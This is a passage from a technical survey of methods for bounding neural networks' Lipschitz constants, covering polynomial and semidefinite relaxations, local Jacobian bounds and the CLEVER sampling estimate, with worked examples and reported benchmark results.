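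Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, which can be one class score or the difference between two. Let wₖⱼ be the weight from input j to hidden neuron k, vₖ that neuron's output weight, and sₖ its gate. The gradient's entry for input j is then Σₖ vₖwₖⱼsₖ.

For ℓ∞ inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative, so this sum is the largest value of

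p(s, t) = Σₖ Σⱼ vₖ wₖⱼ sₖ tⱼ

over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. If the gates range over the patterns that actually occur, the maximum of p is the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. If every gate may take any value from 0 to 1, the maximum is the gate maximum for ℓ∞.

For the ramp, p is (s₁ − s₂)t, and for the split identity it is (s₁ + s₂)t. With free gates, their maxima are 1 and 2, the same as in ℓ2.

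In a deeper network, p has one term for every path from an input to the output, and each term includes the gates of all neurons on its path. The degree of p therefore equals the number of weight matrices. Maximizing such a polynomial is NP-hard in general, so practical methods compute a provable upper bound on the maximum.

### LiPopt: proving a bound with products

A number λ is an upper bound on p if λ − p is never negative for the allowed values of s and t. Latorre and colleagues' method, LiPopt, proves this by writing λ − p as a sum of products that cannot be negative. The factors of these products are s, 1 − s, 1 + t and 1 − t, each of which is nonnegative over the allowed range. For the ramp, a proof that 1 is an upper bound is

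1 − (s₁ − s₂)t = ½(1 + t)(1 − s₁) + ½(1 + t)s₂ + ½(1 − t)s₁ + ½(1 − t)(1 − s₂).

Expanding the right side confirms that the two sides are equal, and no term on the right can be negative.

To find such a proof, LiPopt lists all products up to a chosen degree k and gives each an unknown nonnegative coefficient. Matching the coefficients of each monomial on both sides gives linear equations in λ and the unknowns, so finding the smallest λ is a linear program.

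The degree k must be at least the degree of p, or the products cannot match p's highest-degree terms. Any solution gives a valid Lipschitz bound. As k grows, the bounds never get worse, and a theorem by Krivine guarantees that they converge to the gate maximum.

The lowest usable degree can be loose. With one hidden layer and k = 2, the bound is always at least

½ Σₖ Σⱼ |vₖ wₖⱼ|,

which is half of the absolute-value bound that Pintore and Després use for ℓ∞. The reason is that products of degree 2 constrain only two variables at a time. For any one gate and sign, the gate can be open half the time, with the sign always chosen to match it, so that their term averages ½|vₖwₖⱼ|. Usually no joint setting of all gates and signs achieves this for every pair at once, but products of degree 2 cannot rule it out.

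Raising the degree k takes much more computation because the number of products of n variables grows as nᵏ. An MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons has more than 1.5 million products of degree up to 2 and more than 900 million of degree up to 3.

Sparse connections reduce the number of products. LiPopt forms one group of variables for each neuron in the last hidden layer, containing that neuron's gate and everything with a path to the neuron. It uses only products whose variables all belong to the same group. With m groups of at most g variables, the number of products grows as m·gᵏ. The groups stay small in a convolutional network because each neuron depends on a small patch of the image. The saving is much smaller in a fully connected network, where each group contains all the inputs and all the earlier neurons.

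The bounds converge to the gate maximum only if the groups overlap in a particular way, a condition that can fail for sparse networks. They remain valid even then, because every solution still proves a bound.

Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, after removing 95% of its weights without losing test accuracy. For the score of the digit 8, they obtained these ℓ∞ values:

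| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at 50,000 random points (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product bound | 691.5 |

The degree-4 bound is at most 5% above the true constant, since the constant is at least 84.2.

The theorem requires a differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU. It covers softplus, which is a smooth version of ReLU, and ELU, which replaces ReLU's flat part with an exponential curve. Both have slopes between 0 and 1. The bound still holds for ReLU networks because free gates cover the whole Clarke Jacobian.

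### Tying the gates to the inputs

LiPopt's gates are free, so it cannot go below the gate maximum. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, add the conditions that determine each gate. If z is the value entering a ReLU neuron and u is its gate, the conditions are

u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)z ≥ 0.

The first constraint forces u to be 0 or 1, and the second makes it 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Since z depends on the input and the biases, the polynomial problem now excludes gate patterns that no input produces.

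For example, if the second bias of the split identity is changed from 0 to −0.1, no input can open both gates. The maximum under Chen's conditions is then 1, which is exact, while the gate maximum is still 2. With the original biases, both neurons receive z = 0 at x = 0, so the conditions allow both gates to be 1 and the maximum is 2. Chen and colleagues prove that their formulation always gives a valid bound, but not that the bound is always exact.

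To bound the new maximum, they use a hierarchy of semidefinite programs that Lasserre introduced in 2001. A polynomial's maximum over the allowed points equals its largest average over all probability distributions on those points. A distribution's moments are the averages of monomials such as u, ut and u²t². They must satisfy certain conditions, including that the average of any squared polynomial is nonnegative. When the moments are arranged in a matrix, this condition means that the matrix must be positive semidefinite.

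The program of order r uses moments up to degree 2r and maximizes the average of p over all numbers that satisfy the conditions. Some of these numbers may not be the moments of any distribution, so the result is an upper bound. A higher order adds conditions and tightens the bound, but the matrix grows quickly. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, the problem has 2,568 variables, so the order-1 matrix has 2,569 rows and the order-2 matrix would have about 3.3 million.

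Chen and colleagues therefore apply order 1 to all variables together and order 2 only to small groups, such as one gate and the value entering its neuron. Each group needs a matrix with only six rows. They call this method HR-2. Another version, HR-1, uses only first-order conditions and takes less computation. With two hidden layers, p is cubic, so both versions need extra matrices for the products of one sign and two gates. With 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, this can require 16,000 small matrices.

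They compared the methods on random networks, with the sparsity parameter set to 80, the densest setting in their tests:

| Method | 80 inputs, 80 hidden neurons | 40 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled lower bound | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| Chen's relaxation | 2.68 (HR-2, 9.8 s) | 2.05 (HR-1, 174 s) |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 4.68 (71 s) | 3.57 (6.3 s) |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | out of memory | out of memory |

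LiPopt did better on sparser networks. With the parameter at 20, LiPopt at degree 4 reduced the bound for the deeper network to 0.29, compared with 0.50 for HR-1. To avoid numerical problems, Chen's group restricted inputs to between −10 and 10 even when computing what they call global constants, so their bounds are proven only for that range.

For a trained MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, HR-2 gave an upper bound of 14.56 after 3.4 hours. A first-order semidefinite relaxation gave 17.85 in 48 minutes, and the sampled lower bound was 9.69. LiPopt ran out of memory at degree 3. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022), a longer treatment of these methods, repeats the comparison with the same outcome.

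Chen and colleagues then tried to certify this network's test images, using a separate bound for the difference between each pair of scores. The 45 bounds held over a box containing every valid image, so they could be reused for the whole test set. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, this method certified 67.6% of the images, compared with 65% for an earlier semidefinite method. The gate conditions and the higher order improved the certificates only slightly here.

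### A relaxation with a guaranteed factor

For one hidden layer, a simpler semidefinite program gives a bound guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the gate maximum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used essentially this program in 2018, and Latorre and colleagues noted that such a guarantee follows from earlier work by Ye. Wang, Prakriya and Jha derived the factor from Grothendieck's inequality in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022).

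The polynomial p reaches its maximum when every gate is 0 or 1 and every tⱼ is −1 or 1. Writing each gate as sₖ = ½(σₖ + 1), where σₖ is −1 or 1, gives

p = ½ Σₖ Σⱼ vₖ wₖⱼ (σₖ + τ) tⱼ, with τ = 1.

Letting τ also be −1 does not change the maximum, because flipping every sign at once leaves p unchanged. Each term is now a multiple of a product of two signs, one from t and the other from σ or τ.

The relaxation replaces every sign with a unit vector and every product of signs with a dot product. Ordinary signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the relaxed maximum is at least the original one. For example, the expression

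t₁r₁ + t₁r₂ + t₂r₁ − t₂r₂

is at most 2 when all four variables are signs. With unit vectors it reaches 2√2 ≈ 2.83, if t₁ and t₂ are perpendicular and r₁ and r₂ lie at 45 degrees to them. A semidefinite program can find the best vectors in polynomial time.

Grothendieck's inequality states that for any expression of this kind, whatever its coefficients and number of variables, vectors can increase the maximum by at most a fixed factor. The exact factor is unknown, but it is below 1.783. Therefore

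gate maximum ≤ relaxation ≤ 1.783 · gate maximum.

A related inequality gives a factor of √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 for ℓ2. Wang, Prakriya and Jha also prove that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of the ℓ2 relaxation for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and that the two have the same value. LipSDP-Neuron's bound for these networks is therefore at most about 25% above the ℓ2 gate maximum.

A better guaranteed factor is unlikely for either norm, because the relaxations approximate matrix norms that are hard to approximate within a smaller factor. Improving on √(π/2) is NP-hard, and improving on Grothendieck's constant is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture, an open hypothesis in complexity theory, is true.

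### Why the guarantee does not contradict the hardness results

A guaranteed factor is consistent with the theorem that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, because that theorem concerns networks with two hidden layers and the guarantee covers only networks with one. The guarantee also compares the relaxation with the gate maximum rather than with the true Lipschitz constant.

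For the split identity, the relaxation gives 2 and the true constant is 1, so their ratio exceeds 1.783. The ratio can be infinite even with one hidden layer. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Its two gates always open together, but the relaxation treats them as independent. Opening only the first gives a slope of 1, so the bound is at least 1.

### Extending the ℓ∞ program to deeper networks

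Wang, Prakriya and Jha's tool, GeoLIP, also handles deeper networks, though without the guaranteed factor. Its program is equivalent to a modified LipSDP. For an input change u, LipSDP limits the squared output change by ρ‖u‖², with the same ρ for every input. The modified program gives each input its own multiplier and uses

τ₁u₁² + τ₂u₂² + … + τ_d u_d².

If no input changes by more than 1, this sum is at most τ₁ + … + τ_d, and the square root of that total is an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound. Setting all the multipliers to ρ gives √d · √ρ, which is LipSDP's bound after the usual conversion, so the modified program's bound is never worse. For a ReLU network whose output depends on only one of 784 pixels, the other 783 multipliers can be 0, which avoids the factor of √784 = 28.

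Wang, Prakriya and Jha tested GeoLIP on MNIST networks, again using the score of the digit 8. Times are averages per class, and the tools used different solvers:

| Hidden layers | Sampled lower bound | GeoLIP | LiPopt, degree 2 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 neurons | 175.2 | 185.2 (22 s) | 259.4 (1,572 s) | 578.5 |
| 1 of 256 neurons | 307.0 | 425.0 (71 s) | 1,011.7 (2,690 s) | 2,697 |
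| 7 of 64 neurons | 1,131 | 8,327 (330 s) | – | 82 million |

They ran LiPopt only at degree 2, its loosest setting for one hidden layer. They projected that degree 3 would take at least 200 hours on a fully connected network with just 8 hidden neurons. They did not compare GeoLIP with HR-2 because Chen's code was not available.

For the network with 16 hidden neurons, they also tried every gate pattern and found a gate maximum of 175.2, the same as the sampled lower bound. Free gates therefore do not loosen the bound on this network, and GeoLIP's excess of about 6% comes entirely from replacing signs with vectors.

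For the deepest network, GeoLIP's bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the product bound but still 7.4 times the sampled lower bound. That gap could come from the relaxation, the free gates, or steep regions that the random samples missed, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

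## Local bounds from the range of the network's Jacobian

Even the exact global Lipschitz constant may certify only a small radius, because it bounds the slope at every input by the network's steepest slope. At x = 3, on the flat part of the ramp, the global constant certifies a radius of only ½, while a local constant certifies 2.

The narrower the steep part, the more a global constant loses. The network

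100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.01)

also climbs from 0 to 1, but over a hundredth of the distance, so its global constant is 100. If the decision boundary is again at height ½, the lead at x = 3 is ½ and the global constant certifies a radius of 0.005. The boundary is 2.995 away. A local bound can certify a radius of 2.99, because the network is flat on the whole ball of that size.

### Attention has no finite global constant

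For some networks, only local bounds exist. Attention is the layer that lets a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, combine information from different positions in a text. Each position holds a vector, which standard dot-product attention replaces with a weighted average over all positions. The weights are exponentials of dot products between the vectors, scaled to add up to 1.

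Take three positions that hold the single numbers x, s and −s, and set all the layer's own weight matrices to 1. The output at the first position is

y = (x·e^(x²) + s·e^(xs) − s·e^(−xs)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xs) + e^(−xs)).

At x = 0 the three weights are equal, and the derivative of y with respect to x is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. The derivative grows without limit as s grows, so no finite number bounds the slope over all inputs. If x and s stay within a bounded box, the derivative has a largest value, so a local Lipschitz constant exists.

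The methods below apply to networks of linear layers and activation functions that act on one neuron at a time.

### From neuron ranges to a bound on the slope

A local bound for a ReLU network takes four steps:

1. Find a lower and an upper limit for the value entering each neuron over the region, using interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation.
2. Fix the gate of every stable neuron at 0 or 1.
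3. Let the gate of every unstable neuron take any value from 0 to 1.
4. Bound the norm of WₘDₘ₋₁…D₁W₁ over all the remaining gate settings.

The result is a valid Lipschitz bound on any convex region, because these gate settings include every matrix in the Clarke Jacobian.

For the ramp with x between 2 and 4, the first neuron receives values from 2 to 4 and the second from 1 to 3. Both gates are open throughout, so the slope is 1 − 1 = 0 and the bound is exact.

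For the split identity with x between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons are unstable. The slope is s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two gates, so the bound is 2 when both gates are free. Splitting the region at zero lowers the bound to the true constant. On the right half the first gate is open and the second is closed, and on the left half the reverse is true, so each half has slope 1. A straight line from a point in one half to a point in the other passes through zero, so the larger of the two halves' bounds holds for the whole region.

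The fourth step is the hard one because there can be too many gate patterns to check. Practical methods therefore bound the norm without listing the patterns.

### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lip, which computes lower and upper bounds on every entry of the Jacobian, one layer at a time. Each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix products in an ordinary forward pass.

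Bounding each entry separately ignores the fact that several entries can depend on the same gate. Consider a network with inputs x and y. Two first-layer neurons stay open over the region and output y + x and y − x, plus constants. A second-layer neuron with an uncertain gate t adds these values to produce the network's output. The derivative of that output with respect to each first-layer neuron is t, which lies between 0 and 1. The derivative with respect to x is the first of these derivatives minus the second, so separate limits allow any value from −1 to 1. The actual value is t − t = 0, because both derivatives depend on the same gate.

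*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) recovers part of this loss by working backward through the layers and using the sign of each entry a in the part of the Jacobian already computed. Each term of the next entry is the product of a, a gate s and a weight w. If a is never negative, the term is largest when s takes its maximum value for positive w and its minimum value for negative w, so the gate can be replaced by a fixed number.

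RecurJac can then merge the weight matrices on either side of the fixed gates into one and start again on a network with one fewer layer. In the example above, the merged weight for x is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so both limits on the derivative are 0. If a can have either sign, RecurJac uses the limits for a instead.

Bounding the ℓ∞ constant of a single score requires a bound on the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries, and here too, combining entries before bounding them can give a tighter result. If two entries are t and 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1, their separate maxima add up to 2, but their sum is always 1. RecurJac adds up the entries with known signs and bounds the total.

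These refinements increase Fast-Lip's computation by at most a factor of the network's depth. On a CIFAR-10 network with nine hidden layers of up to 2,048 neurons, Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds per bound on one processor core, and RecurJac took 10.5 seconds. RecurJac can also run forward from the input, which sometimes gives slightly tighter bounds. But it then repeats the calculation for each input instead of each output, which took an hour on this network.

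Zhang and colleagues handle max pooling by rewriting it with ReLUs:

max(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(−h₂).

The last two terms are the split identity applied to h₂, so this rewriting can loosen the bound wherever h₂ might change sign. This does not happen when pooling follows a ReLU layer, as it usually does, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

### Adding up slopes over growing balls

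For the ramp at x = 3, the best single ball gives a certified radius smaller than 2.5, the distance to the decision boundary. RecurJac uses a series of balls to get certificates that reach closer to the boundary.

Let L(t) be a Lipschitz bound for the lead on the ball of radius t. Along a straight line from the centre, the slope at distance t is at most L(t). By distance R, the lead has therefore fallen by at most

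∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt,

and the prediction cannot change while this integral is smaller than the original lead. For the ramp, L(t) is 0 up to t = 2 and 1 beyond it, so for R above 2 the integral is R − 2. It reaches the lead of ½ at R = 2.5, exactly where the boundary is.

A program can replace the integral with a sum by cutting the distance into short steps and using the bound at the outer edge of each step. The result is still valid because a bound on the larger ball also holds at every smaller distance. Zhang and colleagues used 30 steps.

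They tested the method on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Some had undergone adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, here with perturbations of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞. The table gives the average ℓ∞ radius over 100 images within which the runner-up class could not overtake the predicted class:

| Layers | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ordinary | 0.0180 | 0.0226 |
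| 3 | adversarial | 0.0964 | 0.1157 |
| 4 | ordinary | 0.0160 | 0.0210 |
| 4 | adversarial | 0.0423 | 0.0735 |

RecurJac's advantage is largest on the deeper adversarially trained network, where its radius is 74% larger. Even the best average radius is well below the 0.3 used in training. A full certificate would also have to rule out the other eight classes, which can only reduce these radii.

### A linear relaxation for an uncertain gate

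RecurJac's main weakness is how it bounds the product of an uncertain gate s and an entry a that can have either sign. If a lies between L < 0 and U > 0, RecurJac uses only the constant bounds L ≤ s·a ≤ U. Shi and colleagues use bounds that depend on a.

Since s is between 0 and 1, the product s·a is at most max(a, 0) and at least min(a, 0). The upper limit is a ReLU, and the lower limit is a ReLU flipped in both directions. A straight line through the endpoints of each gives

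L(U − a)/(U − L) ≤ s·a ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L).

The area between these lines is half the area between RecurJac's constants for any L and U. Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid line is tighter at any point between L and U.

For example, suppose the derivative with respect to some input is s·a − 2t, where s and t are uncertain gates and the entry a = 2t − 1 lies between −1 and 1. RecurJac places s·a between −1 and 1 and −2t between −2 and 0. The derivative therefore lies between −3 and 1, which gives a bound of 3 on its absolute value.

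With the lines, s·a lies between (a − 1)/2 = t − 1 and (a + 1)/2 = t. The derivative then lies between −1 − t and −t, so it is between −2 and 0. The bound is 2, which is the best possible with free gates because s = 0 and t = 1 give a derivative of −2. The lines give a tighter result because they keep the relation between a and t.

The full method treats the chain rule as a computation that starts from Jₘ = Wₘ, obtains each further matrix as Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁DᵢWᵢ, and ends with the ℓ∞ norm of J₁. Linear bound propagation then runs through this computation in reverse. It replaces each absolute value in the norm with a line above it, then replaces the uncertain products with their bounding lines until it reaches the constant matrix Wₘ. Using RecurJac's constants instead of lines for entries that can have either sign reproduces RecurJac.

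This calculation uses only the gates' ranges, so it does not account for which gates can be open together. For the split identity between −0.5 and 0.5, its bound is still 2.

Bounds on the Jacobian's individual entries are also useful without computing a norm. If they show that the derivative with respect to an input is positive throughout a region, the output must rise with that input there. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. For 100 people, they varied one feature over its full range and held the others fixed. The linear relaxation proved that the score for high income rises with education in 58% of cases and with weekly working hours in 98%. RecurJac proved the same for education in 55% of cases and for working hours in 95%.

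### Branch and bound on the gates

More computation can tighten the bound further. Shi and colleagues choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron's gate closed and one with it open. They bound each case separately, and the larger of the two bounds holds for the original problem. The program then splits the cases with the largest bounds again. It can stop at any time, because the largest bound among the remaining cases is always valid.

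The choice of neuron matters because there is time for only a limited number of splits. To estimate how much each split would help, the program multiplies the area between the two lines for s·a, which is ½(U − L)², by the weight of s·a in the current bound. It then splits the neuron with the highest estimate.

In the procedure that Shi and colleagues describe, splitting a neuron leaves the ranges of all other neurons unchanged, so the bound for the split identity never improves. If the first gate is open, x is positive and the second gate must be closed, but the program still treats the second gate as uncertain. The case with both gates open therefore remains after every split and gives a bound of 2. Splitting the input region at zero works because it updates both neurons' ranges.

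One of their experiments probably shows the same effect. On a small network, branch and bound stopped after 13.5 seconds, well before its 60-second limit, with a bound of 15.82, while the exact constant was 15.71. The program stops early only when no case is left to split, and by then every gate has a fixed value. The remaining excess therefore seems to come from combinations of gate values that no input in the region produces.

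### How the bounds change with the size of the region

That network has 16 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and was trained on synthetic data. The table shows ℓ∞ bounds for regions of different radius ε around one input. The last row comes from a mixed-integer solver, which did not finish within 1,000 seconds for the two larger regions.

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
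|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| Linear relaxation | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| With branch and bound | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| Exact constant | 15.49 | 15.71 | – | – |

In the smallest region, all the local methods agree with the exact constant to two decimal places. As the region grows, more neurons become unstable and the methods' bounds diverge. At ε = 0.2, RecurJac's bound is four times its value at ε = 0.01.

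RecurJac's value of 65.28 should not exceed the product bound of 33.02, because every entry of the Jacobian that RecurJac computes is at most the matching entry of |Wₘ|…|W₁|, and the ℓ∞ norm of that matrix never exceeds the product of the layers' norms. Perhaps the rows measure different quantities. For instance, the product bound might be for single scores and the other rows for a difference of two scores, which can have a constant twice as large. The comparison with the product bound is therefore less certain than the comparison among the local methods.

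The gap between those methods grows with depth. For a network with eight layers of 32 neurons at ε = 0.1, RecurJac gave a bound of 195.2, the linear relaxation 35.6, and branch and bound 30.3.

### Results on image classifiers

Shi and colleagues also tested networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They averaged the ℓ∞ bounds over 100 test images. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they computed the constants in the RecurJac column with their own implementation, because the original code could not handle those networks. The paper's tables do not list the radius of the region for any of the image networks.

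| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Time for relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5.0 s |
| MNIST, 2 convolutions | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 2 convolutions | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
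| TinyImageNet, 4 convolutions | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

Branch and bound lowered the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397 in 52 seconds. LipBaB, an earlier branch-and-bound method that relies on interval arithmetic, gave a bound of 948 after about a minute. For the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branching lowered the bound by 0.3%, from 5,473 to 5,459. The convolutional network has 8,972 hidden neurons, compared with 40 in the fully connected one, so a minute of splitting resolves only a small share of its uncertain gates.

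The larger CIFAR-10 network shows how far these bounds are from a useful certificate. The relaxation improves on the product by a factor of about 350. In ℓ∞ the certified radius is the margin divided by twice the Lipschitz bound, so with a generous margin of 10 it is

10 / (2 · 1,049,448) ≈ 0.0000048.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1/800 of one brightness level. Certifying robustness to a change of one level would require a margin of more than 8,200.

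The same margin of 10 gives a radius of about a twentieth of a level for the larger TinyImageNet network. For the fully connected MNIST network, using branch and bound, it gives about three levels if the region is at least that large. Bounding each score difference separately could increase all these radii.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still difficult to scale to residual networks with tens of convolutional layers. They also mention two related approaches. ZLip encloses the Jacobian in zonotopes and focuses on generative models, while a method from Laurel and co-authors bounds the Clarke Jacobian for perturbations that can be described by a single number.

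### Local semidefinite bounds in ℓ2

Linear bound propagation bounds each entry of the Jacobian separately, which suits the ℓ∞ norm. Shi and colleagues warn that their bounds may become much looser in ℓ2. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* computes local ℓ2 bounds over an ℓ2 ball of radius δ by narrowing the slope intervals in LipSDP.

The method follows ECLipsE's recursion, which passes a matrix Mᵢ from each layer to the next. At layer i it does the following:

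1. Compute the diagonal entries of Fᵢ = WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. The square root of entry k is a Lipschitz bound for the map from the network's input to the value entering neuron k.
2. Multiply this bound by δ. The neuron's value can move no further than this from its value at the centre of the ball, which gives its range.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function on that range.
4. Choose the multipliers for the layer with a small semidefinite program that uses these slopes, and compute Mᵢ.

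The bounds for early layers therefore help narrow the range of slopes in later ones. Computation grows in proportion to depth, as in ECLipsE.

Local bounds also help with smooth activation functions, even though these have no stable gates. If the value entering a tanh neuron lies between 2 and 4, its slope lies between about 0.001 and 0.071, while a global bound has to allow for a slope of 1. As the ball shrinks, each neuron's slope interval shrinks to a point. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reports that the bounds then approach the norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre.

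The general rule in the third step is correct, but the paper's formula for tanh gives too low an upper limit when the range contains zero, where the slope is largest. For a range from a to b, the formula uses the slope at whichever of a and b is closer to zero. On the range from −1 to 1 it gives 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1, so a bound that used 0.42 could be false. RecurJac avoids this error for such functions by using the slope at zero whenever the range contains zero. For ReLU, the paper's limits are 0 and 1 for every range. These are valid but looser than necessary for stable neurons, for which the general rule would give the exact slope.

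The paper also proves that narrower slope intervals never worsen the best bound. This theorem applies to the full semidefinite program with all multipliers chosen together, so it does not by itself cover multipliers chosen one layer at a time.

A faster variant uses a closed-form formula instead of semidefinite programs. To get this formula, it sets the lower slope limit of every increasing activation to 0. For a ReLU network, it can therefore use the knowledge that a gate is closed, but not that a gate is open. Both of the ramp's gates are open near x = 3, so the variant returns √2, the same as ECLipsE-Fast's global bound, although the local constant is 0.

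## Estimates from sampled gradients, and why they certify nothing

For large networks, bounds on the Jacobian over a region become loose and slow to compute, but the gradient at a single input still takes little computation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used sampled gradients to estimate local Lipschitz constants for ImageNet classifiers with 150,528 input values. Their method, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), returns a distance that resembles a certified radius but is not proven to be one.

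### How CLEVER computes its score

Let g be the predicted class's lead over one rival. CLEVER takes the following steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around the input, compute the dual norm of g's gradient at each, and keep the largest value.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has an upper endpoint, beyond which the probability is zero.
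4. Use the endpoint a as the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the smaller of g(x)/a and R.

CLEVER repeats the calculation for each rival and keeps the smallest score. Weng and colleagues set R = 5 in all their experiments. A batch for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, took 8.9 seconds on one graphics card, so 500 batches take about 74 minutes per rival. They found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

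The last step applies Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate but replaces the bound on the Lipschitz constant with an estimate, so the score is too high whenever the estimate is too low.

An older method, published by Wood and Zhang in 1996, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to slopes between pairs of sampled points. It works poorly for functions of many inputs because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a linear function of 784 inputs, the slope between two random points is typically about 1/√784 = 1/28 of the gradient's length. Sampling gradients avoids this underestimate but can still miss the points where the gradient is largest.

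### What extreme value theory promises

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random numbers, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. Its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of n independent samples from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows, and the limit is not concentrated on a single number, then the limit belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family.

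Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because it is the only one of the three extreme value families with a finite upper endpoint, and the gradient norm cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant. But the maxima of a bounded quantity can also converge to a Gumbel distribution, or to none of the three.

ReLU networks fail the theorem's condition. Weng and colleagues themselves prove in an appendix that with one hidden layer the gradient norm takes finitely many values, at most one for each linear piece. Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many pieces, so the same is true of them. The largest value therefore has some positive probability p, and the maximum of n samples equals that value with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 1 as n grows. The limiting distribution is concentrated on a single number, however the maximum is rescaled.

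A network with very many pieces may still produce maxima that look like a smooth distribution. Weng and colleagues checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a sample departs from a given distribution. In every setting, the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5% level for at least 93% of images, and in most settings it did not reject it for nearly all images. But they fitted each distribution to the same maxima they tested it on, which makes rejection less likely. A good fit also describes only the sampled gradients, so it cannot rule out a steep region that the samples missed.

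### How sampling misses the steepest region

If a steep region fills one millionth of the ball, the probability that all 512,000 points miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^512,000 ≈ 0.60.

A narrower version of the earlier ramp shows the consequence. The network

100,000·ReLU(x) − 100,000·ReLU(x − 0.00001)

climbs from 0 to 1 just to the right of zero and is flat everywhere else. Let its decision boundary be at height ½, and take the input x = 3 with R = 5. The steep part fills one millionth of the interval from −2 to 8. With probability 60%, every sampled gradient is 0, so the estimated constant is 0 and the score is 5. The prediction actually changes at a distance of just under 3.

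In high dimensions, uniform sampling also rarely picks points near the input. The volume of a ball in 784 dimensions grows as the 784th power of its radius, so the chance that a point sampled from a ball of radius 5 lies within 4.5 of the centre is 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶. For an MNIST image with a score near 1, essentially all the sampled gradients therefore come from far outside the region that the score describes.

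The fitted endpoint is never below the largest sampled gradient, because a distribution that ended lower would give that sample probability zero. If the samples reached the steepest region, the endpoint is at least the true constant, and the score does not overstate the network's robustness. Otherwise the endpoint can be above or below the true constant, and the samples do not show which case applies. Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER's estimates with exact constants and found some too high and others too low.

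The original experiments already contained evidence of unsafe scores. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples. A score above that distance cannot be a valid certified radius. For Inception-v3 in ℓ2, the score exceeded the distance for 25% of images when the attack targeted the least likely class, 23% for a random class and 15% for the runner-up. For the other two ImageNet networks, the rate was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the differences between the scores and the attack distances for Inception-v3 were fairly small.

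Of the 33 average ℓ2 scores they report, five exceed the average attack distance for the same images:

| Network | Target class | Average score | Average attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | random | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 |
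| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 |

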